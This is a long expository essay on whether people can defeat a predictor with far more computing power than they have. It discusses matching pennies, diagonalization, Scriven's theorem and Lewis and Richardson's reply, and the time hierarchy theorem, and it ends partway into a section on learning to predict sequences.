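# Whether people can defeat a predictor that has far more computing power than they have

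## The predictor, the person who resists, and what counts as defeat

Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists have all asked whether anyone can predict a person who is set on proving the prediction wrong. The quickest argument that no one can takes up less than a page. Josef Rukavicka published it as a note in a mathematics journal, and the computer scientist Richard Lipton examined it on his blog (Lipton (2014), *Laplace's Demon*). A person asks a prediction machine whether they will watch television or listen to the radio that evening, then does the opposite of what it predicts. The machine is wrong, so Rukavicka concludes that no device that predicts the future can exist.

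One of Lipton's readers noticed that the argument does not depend on free will, since a gadget that outputs "no" when given "yes", and "yes" when given "no", would do as well as a person. The same reader noticed that the argument shows only that nobody can make infallible public announcements about the future on demand. It does not rule out a machine that makes infallible forecasts without announcing them.

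If a machine keeps its forecast secret, the obvious way for a person to defeat it is to work out the forecast and then do something else. The standard reply is that people can't do this if the machine has vastly more computing power than they have. In the slides *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard calls the contest a "computational resources arms race", in which a side that can simulate every possible opponent always wins. If that is right, the logical limit on prediction is real, but people can never exploit it. How good the reply is depends on what counts as learning a prediction and as beating a predictor, and writers on the subject don't all agree on this.

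### Matching pennies

The *predictor* is the person or machine that tries to say in advance what someone will choose. The *avoider* is a person or device whose overriding aim is to make the prediction of its own choice false. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls such a person "contrapredictive", and Hibbard uses the term "evader". For Scriven's avoider, proving the predictor wrong outweighs anything they could gain by choosing between the options on their merits. He thinks this motive is common in "cards, business, love, and war". The avoider must also be able to take either option. Another of Lipton's readers pointed out that if the machine predicts you will spend the evening helping your daughter out of a flooded house, you may not feel free to stay at home with the radio.

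Game theorists' standard model of this contest is called matching pennies. The avoider picks 0 or 1. The predictor, without seeing the pick, names 0 or 1. The predictor wins if the two match, and otherwise the avoider wins.

Say the avoider picks 1 with probability p and the predictor, independently, names 1 with probability q. The predictor is then right with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The expression equals 1/2 whenever p or q is 1/2, so each side can guarantee a 1/2 chance of winning by tossing a fair coin, without knowing anything about the other. Neither can guarantee more, because the other side can also toss a coin. This 1/2 is the *value* of the game. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so the value is 0. It notes that the game's only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player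 gains by switching alone) is for both players to toss fair coins. With n options instead of two, an avoider who picks evenly at random cuts the predictor's chance of winning to 1/n.

The guarantee holds only if the tosses stay hidden until both sides have committed to their choices. The avoider doesn't have to be clever, and giving the predictor more computing power doesn't change the guarantee. How well real people can randomize is a separate question.

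The predictor is right half the time only if somebody plays safe, though. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) write in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that it is easy not to lose but hard to catch every opportunity to win, because recognizing that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily difficult. To be right more than half the time, the predictor has to find a pattern in the avoider's picks, and the avoider can push that rate below half only by knowing something about what the predictor will name.

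### Diagonalization

To *diagonalize* is to obtain another party's prediction of your action and then do something else, so that the prediction is wrong. The word comes from a proof by Georg Cantor about infinite lists, and a small table shows how the method works. Each row is for a predictor, each column is for a situation in which the avoider must pick 0 or 1, and each entry is that predictor's forecast of the pick.

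| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor B | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor C | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Predictor D | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| The avoider's picks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal entries, in bold, are 0, 1, 0, 0. Flipping each one gives 1, 0, 1, 1, which is the avoider's behaviour in the bottom row. It differs from A's forecasts in situation 1, B's in situation 2, C's in situation 3 and D's in situation 4, so it matches none of the predictors' rows. Adding a fifth predictor would not help, because one could add a fifth situation and flip that diagonal entry too. The same is true for a list of any length.

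The bottom row certainly exists, but most of the dispute about computing power is about whether a given person could follow it. To follow it in situation 3, the avoider has to know what C has forecast for that situation. The table is written as if the avoider already knows this.

The best-known use of this step is the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. If some program could always tell, a programmer could use it to build a second program that reads any program's text, checks whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. Run on its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) sets this out as a grid like the one above, with programs for rows, their encoded texts for columns,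 and a "Liar program" that flips the diagonal.

Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the paper contains neither the word "halt" nor the self-referential argument, which Stephen Kleene gave in a 1952 book. They still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, since he proved closely related problems unsolvable. They also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who sees in the halting proof an old argument that perfect introspection is impossible, because if you could work out what you were going to do ten seconds from now, you could then do something else.

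The analogy with a person holds only in part, because the troublesome program contains the supposed halting-solver and can run it at any time, while a person facing a large machine has no copy of that machine to run.

(A warning about vocabulary. habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, uses "diagonalizing" for almost the reverse situation, where a stronger agent cheaply predicts everything a weaker one will do and picks its own moves accordingly. Here the word always means making a prediction of oneself false.)

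### How the avoider comes to know the prediction

An avoider who has the same data and methods as the predictor can repeat the predictor's calculation and learn the result without being told. This is *recomputing the prediction*, the case that Scriven's proof of unpredictability deals with.

But the avoider may hear the prediction, as Rukavicka's television-watcher does, or the predictor may reveal it by acting on it. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who refuses an applicant collision cover because of his dreadful driving record. The refusal shows the applicant that the agent expects him to have another serious accident, and he may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Announcements and revealing actions are both *leaks*, because the avoider learns the prediction without computing it.

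The reply that the predictor has far more computing power applies only if the person has to recompute the prediction. Suppose a machine uses a year of supercomputer time to work out whether someone will pick 0 or 1, then prints "1" where they can see it. They can pick 0 without effort. The effort needed to reverse a prediction doesn't depend on how much computation produced it. One commenter on *Diagonalization* makes much the same point, that whoever diagonalizes may want to be a predictor too but doesn't need to be "if the prediction is just given to it".

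Inferring a prediction from the predictor's conduct takes some thought, so one might count it as a small amount of computing, but how plainly the conduct reveals the prediction matters more. A flat refusal of insurance reveals nearly all of it. Scriven also describes someone who smirks at a man wondering whether to marry and claims to know already how he will decide. The smirk reveals that a prediction exists but not what it is, so an avoider who learns only this must still recompute the prediction or flip a coin.

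All of this assumes that the prediction is ready before the person chooses. Lipton criticized Rukavicka for taking this for granted. If predicting what someone will do tomorrow takes more than a day, they have no prediction to defy when they choose, but the prediction also arrives too late to be much use as a forecast.

### Laplace's demon, data and computing power

The most famous predictor comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), a translation of a work first published in 1814, he imagines an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it. If it could also analyse all these data, it would know the whole past and future with certainty. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

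The demon has all the data and unlimited computing power. A real predictor can run short of either, and more of one does not always make up for a lack of the other. Laplace gives an example of each shortage, though he did not write them for this purpose.

Suppose that one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. With no further information, the probability that a ball from urn C is black is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 once you learn that A holds white balls, and to 1 once you learn that B does too. For someone who has not looked into A or B, the answer would still be 1/3 even with the fastest computer ever built. The other example is Halley's comet. Edmond Halley had recognized that several old comets were the same one, and forecast its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. To narrow this down, Alexis Clairaut mostly needed arithmetic. He had to work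 out how Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed the comet's path, and only after what Laplace calls "immense calculations" could he put its closest approach to the sun near the start of April 1759.

Scriven points out that two computers with the same data can make different predictions, because one has found a generalization that the other hasn't. He therefore counts well-confirmed generalizations, along with the data, as part of a predictor's *information*. Finding a new pattern in someone's habits can improve a prediction as much as observing the person again.

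Extra computing power cannot make up for missing data, whichever side lacks it. The predictor may not know the result of a coin toss that the avoider has hidden, and the avoider may never have seen a brain scan that the predictor has.

The demon is also not a fair stand-in for any machine that people might actually face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes predictability from determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix what happens afterwards. Laws could fix the whole future even if no intelligence inside the world had the computing power to work it out. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes a predictor much closer to the one in this dispute, an AI with arbitrarily large computing power and memory that is still bound by the physical laws of our universe. Such a machine might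 do Clairaut's sums in an instant, but it would still have to look inside the urns.

### Kinds of forecast and kinds of defeat

A *point prediction* names one option. A *probability forecast* gives each option a probability, and it is *calibrated* if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) counts both as prediction. He imagines a machine that forecasts all of Alice's choices and lets her check the forecasts afterwards. Where certainty is physically impossible, he requires only accurate probabilities, like those quantum mechanics gives for a radioactive atom.

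Who wins depends heavily on whether the predictor must name each choice or may give probabilities. If the avoider tosses a fair coin, a forecast of "half 0, half 1" is perfectly calibrated, and anyone who cannot foresee the toss can do no better. Yet that forecast does not help the predictor win at matching pennies. The avoider has therefore escaped by the first standard, even though the machine has described the avoider exactly by the second.

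However, an avoider who reads a probability forecast can defeat it. Scriven observes that if a predictor expects someone to choose from a certain half of the options r per cent of the time, that person can choose from it (100 − r) per cent of the time instead. This method fails when r is exactly 50, because the two figures are then the same. The avoider can still falsify that forecast by choosing from the same half every time, but this takes a run of choices, since no single choice can contradict a forecast of 50 per cent.

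"Defeat" has at least three meanings. The weakest is a single wrong prediction, which is enough to refute a claim of infallibility and is all that diagonalization guarantees in the table above. Predictor D is defeated in this sense because it is wrong in situation 4. It is still right in the other three situations, and that would be a good success rate for predicting the direction of penalty kicks.

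A predictor does worse if the avoider holds its accuracy to chance over many rounds, which means a half in matching pennies and 1/n with n equally likely options. Here the predictor might as well not exist. (An avoider who learns every point prediction in time can do better still and bring the accuracy down to zero.)

Finally, a predictor may fail to achieve its practical aim, whatever its score. Scriven gives a Cold War example. The Soviet Union may attack New York or Los Angeles, and American missile defences have a 75 per cent chance of stopping the attack if they are all in the right city, but will almost certainly fail if they are divided between the two. If the defenders guess the city, their chance of stopping the attack is half of 75 per cent, or 37.5 per cent. If the attackers add three more cities to their list, that chance drops to 15 per cent, even though the defenders guess as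 well as before and their missiles are just as good. The attackers have more options, although the added cities are less valuable targets because they are smaller.

A predictor can also be wrong and still succeed. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent predicts that an applicant will have an accident and refuses to cover him. If the applicant takes offence, drives very carefully for years and never has an accident, he has proved the agent wrong, but the company still has no claim to pay.

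## Scriven's proof of unpredictability and the reply of Lewis and Richardson

Scriven did not think that leaks seriously threaten the idea that human behaviour is predictable in principle, since a secret prediction is still a prediction, and even his insurance agent could have kept the forecast to himself. But secrecy does not help against someone who can recompute the prediction and then avoid fulfilling it, and Scriven set out to prove that nobody can make a true prediction about such a person.

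Scriven came to the problem from sociologists' work on self-defeating predictions, such as the pollster George Gallup's forecast that Thomas Dewey would win a presidential election. In his view, such a forecast comes out false because listeners understand it, judge what effect it will have and have a motive to act differently, not because it is published. If that is right, somebody who can work out the forecast without hearing it can also make it false.

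### The theorem and its proof

In Scriven's theorem, the predictor has to infer from a body of information, I, which of n options the avoider will take, where n is at least 2. The theorem has three conditions.

1. The avoider chooses rationally, so as to maximize expected utility. They must take one of the options and are physically able to take any of them.
2. The avoider's wish to falsify the prediction outweighs every difference between the options.
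3. The avoider knows that the predictor is working from I, and has the facilities to calculate whatever I implies about the coming choice before having to make it.

The wish to falsify has an exact definition. Let u be the extra value, to the avoider, of doing something the predictor did not expect. The avoider is contrapredictive if u is greater than the gap between the best option and the worst. Say that three restaurants are worth 3, 5 and 7 to someone, so that the gap is 4, and that surprising the predictor is worth 5. Even the worst restaurant is then worth 8 if it comes as a surprise, which beats the best one at 7 if the predictor has named it. Whatever the predictor names, this diner does better by going somewhere else. (The proof could manage with less. If a surprise were worth only 3, the diner would still abandon the best restaurant for the second best, which would then be worth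 8. If it were worth 1, the diner would go to the best restaurant and let the predictor be right.)

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose I implies that the avoider will take option 4, and suppose this is true. The predictor is rational and accepts I, and so predicts option 4. The avoider also knows I and can calculate what it implies, and so knows the prediction. Since the avoider wants above all to falsify it and can take any option, they take a different one, which contradicts the assumption. So either I implies a false prediction, in which case I itself contains something false, or I implies no prediction.

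Scriven then expands I to include everything anyone could know about the avoider. Knowledge contains nothing false, so I cannot imply a false prediction and must therefore imply none. He concludes that psychologists could never know enough to predict everything that other psychologists do. The avoider could also be a computer, because a programmer can easily give it the contrary motive and the predictor's information. He takes this to refute Laplace by showing that determinism does not imply that every system is predictable in principle.

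Scriven uses an experiment on himself to answer the objection that the words "physically able to take any of them" tacitly assume free will, and that a person about whom we knew everything would have to do what we predicted. Somebody who knows almost nothing about him guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns it the other way. One trial doesn't settle the matter, because an omniscient predictor might have announced the opposite, and perhaps he could not have defied that prediction. But a random guess has an even chance of agreeing with the omniscient predictor, so if he defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them agreed is 1 in 1,024. He can repeat this until he is as sure as he likes that hearing the correct prediction would not prevent him from defying it. He admits that responding to "you will do A" by doing B is a fairly trivial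 feat, and he's right that the proof needs nothing more.

### What the avoider has to know

The condition about knowledge is much more demanding. Suppose a man who owns a car always takes the bus to work, and the predictor keeps a file that records this habit. The man knows about the file, expects the prediction to be "bus", and drives. If the file records only the habit, the predictor is wrong. But if it also records, without the man's knowledge, that he has seen the record of his habit and means to spoil the forecast, the predictor can correctly predict "car". Scriven allows for this exception. A predictor can succeed if the avoider wrongly believes that he knows all the relevant data, the data he knows about point to a definite prediction, and the predictor's actual data show how he will react to that prediction.

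The man can also fail by overestimating what the predictor knows. If he wrongly suspects that there is a note, he will expect the prediction "car" and take the bus. The predictor knows only about the habit, so it predicts "bus" and is right.

Scriven thinks an avoider can usually repair such mistakes. What one observer can learn about a person, another can learn too, so the avoider can hire observers to study the avoider's behaviour. The avoider's mistakes also tend to be revealed when the predictor acts on a prediction. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with secret and useful data to save them until there is a great deal to gain, because using them once may spoil them.

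The same condition has an odd consequence for a device that predicts choices well by unknown means. During the device's trials, there are no grounds for confidence in its readings, so they do not belong to I, and the device can be right every time. Once the trials have shown that it is reliable, its readings become part of I, the avoider knows them, and the device starts to go wrong. This follows only because the theorem's conditions guarantee the avoider access to the readings. The owner of a real device could keep them from the avoider.

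### The gain over choosing at random

An avoider who cannot recompute the prediction can still pick evenly at random among the n options, and then gets the surprise value u with probability 1 − 1/n. An avoider who recomputes the prediction and defies it gets u every time. The gain from recomputing is therefore

u − u(1 − 1/n) = u/n.

If a surprise is worth 12, recomputing gains the avoider 6 with two options, 4 with three and 1 with twelve. So an avoider with many options loses little by being a poor calculator.

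The avoider can get this gain only if I yields a definite prediction to defy, which usually requires that the predictor not know the avoider's motive. Scriven argues that once I includes the motive, it no longer supports predicting any particular option, so the predictor has to guess and the avoider has no calculation to repeat. He grants that in a large class of cases this "essential" unpredictability is nearly the same as the unpredictability of a random choice. The difference he sees is that people ordinarily randomize to make themselves unpredictable, while this avoider ends up choosing more or less at random because prediction is already impossible. It would be hard to tell the two apart just by counting the predictor's successes.

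### Reversing the prediction, or asking a bystander

Many people at first think the avoider is easy to predict. They reason that the avoider always does the opposite of what the predictor says, so the predictor should work out a prediction and reverse it.

Scriven replies that the predictor's task is to name the exact option. If there are a hundred options, "anything but option 4" is a safe forecast, but it leaves ninety-nine possibilities. This answer gets weaker as the number of options falls, and it fails when there are only two, because "not left" means "right". His better answer is that a predictor who knows the avoider's motive cannot derive any prediction from I, and so has nothing to reverse. The predictor may still pick an option without proof, but the avoider may happen to take it, so predicting the opposite isn't certain to succeed either.

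In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson reject Scriven's conclusion but defend him on this point with a simpler answer, which works whether there are two options or a hundred. The predictor may reverse the prediction, reverse it again, or reflect on the whole series of reversals and try to escape it. If this ever ends in a final prediction, the avoider recomputes that prediction and defies it.

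A bystander seems to be in a better position. Someone who watches both parties and can tell that the predictor will say "left" can confidently say "right". Scriven points out that this works only if the avoider does not mind proving the bystander right, or doesn't know what the bystander knows. But he concedes that the avoider cannot defeat everybody with one choice. If one predictor says "left" and another says "right", one of them will be correct whatever the avoider does. With n options an avoider can be sure of falsifying n − 1 predictors at most, and has to decide which of the others to disappoint. (The limit doesn't apply to the diagonal table, where each predictor has a separate situation.)

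### The comparison with Gödel

A bystander may be able to foresee a choice that the predictor can't, if the avoider is unaware of what the bystander knows, so it seems wrong to call the choice unpredictable. Scriven answers this objection by comparing his theorem with one by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that a consistent system of axioms for arithmetic always leaves some true statement about numbers unprovable, provided that one can check mechanically what counts as an axiom. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, so no single statement is unprovable in every system, but the stronger system will have an unprovable true statement of its own. Scriven says that, in the same way, each increase in what people know about someone makes some predictions possible, but for each increase there are new predictions that nobody can make.

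The comparison is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Any true statement that one system cannot prove is provable in another, if only because the other can include it as an axiom. If choices are like that, any choice that one predictor cannot predict may be predictable by a better one.

Karl Popper had already used Gödel's work to argue that self-prediction is impossible in his two-part paper *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), which Takács regards as the first appearance of the whole argument. The first published discussion of Scriven's theorem may be the philosopher Patrick Suppes's *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964). It began as comments that Suppes read at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in May 1963, when Scriven's paper had not yet been published.

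### The Compatibility Premise

Lewis and Richardson accept that an avoider who learns the prediction in time will falsify it. They think the problem with Scriven's proof is an assumption he makes without noticing.

Lewis and Richardson argue that a predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor is as good as a predictor can be. Otherwise, the failure shows merely that "this predictor hasn't got what it takes to predict this avoider". So the predictor must have perfect knowledge of the data and the laws, calculate with perfect reliability, and be able to do *enough* calculation. The avoider must meet the same three requirements, or may be unable to recompute the prediction. Scriven spells out only what the avoider needs, so he never asks whether both can have what they need at the same time.

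Lewis and Richardson accept that the predictor and the avoider can both know everything relevant and make no mistakes. They see a difficulty with both calculating enough, because the more one calculates, the more the other has to. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, which depends partly on the avoider's own calculation of what the predictor will say.

Write a for the amount of calculation available to the avoider and p for the amount available to the predictor. The predictor can finish if p is at least some amount F(a), which depends on a. The avoider can finish if a is at least some amount G(p), which depends on p. Lewis and Richardson call F and G *requirement functions*, though they use words and diagrams where these letters stand. The *Compatibility Premise* is the assumption that there is at least one pair of amounts for which

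p ≥ F(a) and a ≥ G(p).

Lewis and Richardson draw the two possibilities as a pair of diagrams, with the avoider's amount of calculation on the horizontal axis and the predictor's on the vertical axis. One curve bounds the region where the predictor finishes, towards the top, and another bounds the region where the avoider finishes, towards the right. If the premise is true, the regions overlap in the upper right, where both parties can do a lot of calculation. If it is false, the regions don't overlap, so at least one party fails to finish however much calculation each can do.

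In the diagram without an overlap, the predictor succeeds where only the predictor finishes, because the avoider can't learn the prediction and defy it. Where the predictor doesn't finish, the predictor can only make a blind guess, which isn't a valid prediction. The avoider will falsify the guess if they can duplicate it. If they can't, both are guessing, and the predictor may be lucky.

Scriven's proof needs the overlap at the step where the avoider "knows" that the prediction is option 4. By then the predictor must have finished, since otherwise there is no prediction to know, and the avoider must have finished working it out too. Lewis and Richardson say that they can find no reason at all to believe that this is possible, and that the conclusion it leads to seems to them a convincing reason to deny it. On their reading, Scriven has proved that his own hidden premise is false.

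If the world is deterministic, there is a reason to side with Lewis and Richardson besides disliking Scriven's conclusion. The complete facts on Monday, together with the laws of nature, then imply which option the avoider takes on Wednesday, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Scriven has to say that they imply none. Yet he also holds that, quantum effects aside, we could in principle give an exact explanation of the choice after it is made. If the causes and the laws are enough to derive the choice on Thursday, they should have been enough on Monday, even though nobody had finished the derivation by then. He suggests that the explanation might appeal to a law nobody had discovered before. That would explain why people couldn't make the prediction, but presumably the law was already true.

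### Two cases in numbers

Lewis and Richardson leave the requirement functions unspecified, but simple made-up ones show how much depends on their shape.

Suppose each side needs to do half as much calculation as the other, plus 10 units. If the avoider does none, the predictor needs 10 units. The avoider then needs 15 to keep up, which raises the predictor's requirement to 17.5, which raises the avoider's to 18.75. The increases get smaller, and both requirements settle at 20, since half of 20 plus 10 is 20. If each side has 20 units, both can finish their calculations, so the Compatibility Premise is true in this case and Scriven's proof works. The predictor does all the calculation it needs, and its prediction is still wrong.

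If each side needs the *whole* of the other's amount plus 10, their requirements grow without end. The predictor first needs 10, the avoider then needs 20, the predictor 30, the avoider 40, and so on. For both to finish, p would have to be at least a + 10 and a at least p + 10, so each would have to be larger than the other. The premise that both can finish is therefore false, however much computing power they have.

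Lewis and Richardson compare this with Lewis Fry Richardson's study of arms races, in which the amount of weaponry each of two nations thinks it needs depends on how much the other has. Sometimes there is a pair of levels that satisfies both nations, like the 20 and 20 above. When there isn't, each increase by one nation makes the other think it needs more.

The whole-plus-10 rule is probably closer to the contest that Scriven describes. An avoider who repeats the predictor's calculation step by step has to do all of it, plus a little more to choose something else. A predictor who follows the avoider step by step likewise has to do everything the avoider does and a little more. The half-plus-10 rule would require shortcuts on both sides, so that each could work out the other's conclusion with about half the computation the other used to reach it. Some calculations have shortcuts, but it is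 hard to see how both parties could keep halving each other's work.

In the dispute about computing power, however, the people and machines are far from equal. For example, the avoider might have 100 units of computing power and the predictor a million.

| Each side needs | Avoider has | Predictor has | Avoider needs | Predictor needs | Who finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the other's amount plus 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Both |
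| Half the other's amount plus 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,010 | 60 | Predictor only |
| Half the other's amount plus 10 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,010 | 300,010 | Both |
| The other's amount plus 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | Neither |
| The other's amount plus 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 110 | Predictor only |
| The other's amount plus 10 | 1,000,010 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 1,000,020 | Avoider only |

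With 100 units against a million, the avoider loses under both rules. They are short by almost half a million units under the half-plus-10 rule and by almost a million under the whole-plus-10 rule. So one can argue that a person cannot outwit a far more powerful machine by recomputing its predictions without showing that the Compatibility Premise is false. Even if the premise is true, both sides can finish only when their resources are roughly comparable. Under the half-plus-10 rule, an avoider with 100 units can recompute the prediction of a predictor that has between 60 and 180. A predictor with fewer than 60 can't finish, and the avoider can't finish against one with more than 180.

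### Some avoider for every predictor

The Compatibility Premise is easy to accept by accident because of an ambiguity in ordinary English. Lewis and Richardson accept that, given any avoider, a predictor could in principle have enough calculation to finish, and that, given any predictor, an avoider could too. It is natural to summarize these two claims as "both can in principle do enough to finish". But that summary can also mean that the two can both do enough against each other, which is what the premise says and which doesn't follow from the two claims.

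The mistake is to swap the order of "every" and "some". Every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Likewise, every predictor may have some avoider it cannot predict, even if no single avoider can escape every predictor. Under the whole-plus-10 rule, an avoider with 1,000,010 units defeats the predictor with a million. A predictor with 1,000,020 defeats that avoider, an avoider with 1,000,030 defeats that predictor, and so on, so everyone in the series can be beaten. Lewis and Richardson accept the weaker statement, that every predictor has an avoider it cannot predict. But they think Scriven clearly wants the stronger one, since only a person whom no possible predictor could predict would be *essentially* unpredictable.

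Scriven compares his result with Gödel's theorem, by which every system has some statement it cannot prove. He stresses that it does not follow that some statement is unprovable in every system. The halting problem is similar, because every program meant to solve it fails on some case, but for any one case there is a program that prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program that is. Zak (1980), in *On the Essential Unpredictability of Certain Human Actions and Certain Mechanical Processes*, revived the idea that complete prediction is impossible even in a fully determined world, and found striking similarities with the theorems of Gödel, Turing and the logician Alfred Tarski. The similarity with Gödel's and Turing's results supports the weaker claim that every predictor fails for someone, and leaves open whether any particular person escapes all predictors.

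Lewis and Richardson say that Scriven must use the Compatibility Premise to reach the stronger statement. Judging by the numbers above, even the premise would not be enough. It holds under the half-plus-10 rule, yet for any avoider there is a predictor with too much computing power for the avoider to keep up. A single avoider could defeat all predictors only if the amount of computing it needed stayed below some fixed limit, however much the predictor calculated. If 50 units were always enough to find out the prediction, for example, an avoider with 50 units could defy a predictor of any size. A fixed amount is enough to read a leaked prediction, but not to recompute a longer and longer calculation.

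### An avoider with no limits

Lewis and Richardson offer Scriven another way to rescue the stronger statement. Suppose the avoider can do as much calculation as they need and can put off the choice until they have finished. Before choosing, they will either have recomputed the prediction or have found out that the predictor cannot finish. No finite amount of calculation is enough to predict such a person, since the avoider always does a bit more than the predictor can follow. This avoider would be unpredictable in principle whether or not the Compatibility Premise was true.

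Lewis and Richardson reply that an avoider may have any limit, no matter how high, but it does not follow that an avoider may have no limit. If an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. Suppose both are unlimited, so that neither stops before finishing. If one finishes, the other has only a finite calculation to catch up with and can eventually finish too. But if both finish, the Compatibility Premise is true. So if the premise is false, neither ever stops, and the avoider must be capable of *endless* calculation, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

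A defender of Scriven could answer that an unlimited avoider never has to calculate endlessly against a limited predictor. Against one with a million units, under the whole-plus-10 rule, the avoider stops at 1,000,010. The calculation is endless only if the predictor is unlimited too, and perhaps Scriven could do without unlimited predictors. His theorem would then still hold as worded, but it would show only that an unlimited party can outlast any limited one. That would be no use to people, who according to Lewis and Richardson run into "discouragement, fatigue, or death" if a deadline doesn't stop them sooner. Scriven's own theorem includes a deadline, because the avoider must finish calculating before choosing. Lewis and Richardson observe in a note that an unlimited avoider could meet it only with unlimited speed.

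### How much more the predictor needs

The reply therefore shows that avoiders are not unpredictable in principle, at least if their only method is to recompute the prediction. When a predictor fails against such an avoider, it may just have had too little computing power, and a larger predictor could succeed. Scriven's theorem still shows that no predictor of this kind can predict every possible avoider. An avoider with enough units could defeat a machine with a million units, but this doesn't help a person who has only 100.

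Whether the predictor defeats the avoider depends on the requirement functions, which Lewis and Richardson never try to calculate. In both numerical cases, the predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the avoider has, or even less. But if the requirement doubled with every unit the avoider had, predicting someone with 100 units would take 2 to the power of 100, or about 10 to the power of 30, and a million units would be far too few. So we can't tell whether vastly more computing power is enough without knowing how quickly the requirement grows. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson grants that, because of the time hierarchy theorem, predicting an agent might take as much computing power as the agent uses. But he doesn't think this prevents Alice from predicting Bob, since she needs only "a bit more computational power than Bob has".

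## What theorems say about unequal computers

Alice can predict Bob's choices with only "a bit more" computing power than he has if she already has his program and knows what he knows. If she has to work out his program by watching him choose, she may need exponentially more than he has. Computer scientists have proved theorems about both situations, which are easy to confuse.

### The time hierarchy theorem

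In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that a computer with more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. This is the *time hierarchy theorem*, and its proof adds a time limit to the diagonal table.

Suppose the time limit is f(n) steps on an input of n symbols. A program called Contrary takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text for f(n) steps, and gives the opposite yes-or-no answer. If the program hasn't answered by then, Contrary answers "yes". Any program that always answers within the limit therefore differs from Contrary on at least one input, the program's own text. So no program can give all of Contrary's answers within the limit. That includes Contrary itself, which would have to give the opposite of its own answer when run on its own text.

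Contrary doesn't have to exceed the limit, f, by much. It has to run another program step by step while counting the steps, and Hartmanis and Stearns showed that about f squared steps are enough. A year later, F. C. Hennie and Stearns found a faster way to simulate, which multiplies the time by only a constant times the logarithm of f. If f is a trillion steps, the first method takes about a trillion trillion steps, and the second takes about 40 trillion times the constant.

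The proof requires only that Contrary can work out when the time is up without using much more time than the limit itself. This is impossible for some unusual limits. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved that for some of these, even an enormous increase, such as from t steps to 2ᵗ steps, doesn't let a computer solve any new problems. Ordinary limits such as n² or 2ⁿ meet the condition, so these exceptions have little bearing on people and machines.

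An avoider who recomputes a prediction and reverses it does what Contrary does. This method works against predictors that take less time than the avoider has. If the predictor computes for longer than that, the avoider runs out of time before finishing the simulation and has no prediction to reverse, while the predictor can run the avoider's program to the end. The predictor needs only slightly more time than the avoider to do this. In a footnote to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson notes that a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. He therefore sets computational obstacles aside and asks only whether Alice, the predictor, could physically gather the information she needs about Bob.

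That tiny increase in the exponent is enough only for very large inputs. If simulation multiplies the number of steps by a logarithm, n^2.0001 steps are not enough until n has more than 50,000 digits. At realistic sizes, the predictor needs roughly 40 times as many steps as Bob, times a constant that depends on the machine. A predictor with a million times Bob's computing power would probably have far more than it needs. In Lewis and Richardson's terms, the amount of calculation F(a) that the predictor needs is roughly a times the logarithm of a, far less than 2^a.

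### Predicting oneself

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses the same proof to explain why people feel that their decisions are open. He treats decision makers as programs that answer yes or no by a deadline, and counts silence as no, just as a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point must fight. Suppose some method could always predict what any decision maker will decide by that same deadline. Somebody could then build a decision maker that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, which is a contradiction. So any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than making them. Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself takes more work than being yourself, so you can't generally know your decision until you have gone through the process of reaching it.

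*Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, by Calude, Campbell and colleagues, gives a shorter argument for much the same conclusion. Suppose a universal computer (one that can run any program) could predict all its own outputs faster than it could produce them. For each output, some program produces it in the least possible time. But predicting an output is also a way of producing it, so the prediction would have to be faster than the fastest program, which is impossible. The paper connects this with a remark by Gödel, who thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible. He concluded that the theory exists but that "no mischievous person will learn it", because such a person could use it to act in a way that refutes it.

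None of this stops someone else from predicting you. To Aaronson, your free will seems more threatened if someone else can predict you than if you can predict yourself.

### Every predictor fails on some sequence

So far the predictor has had the avoider's program, but in repeated matching pennies it usually has only a record of past picks to learn from. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* studies when such learning is possible. In its definition, a predictor *learns to predict* a sequence of 0s and 1s if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one.

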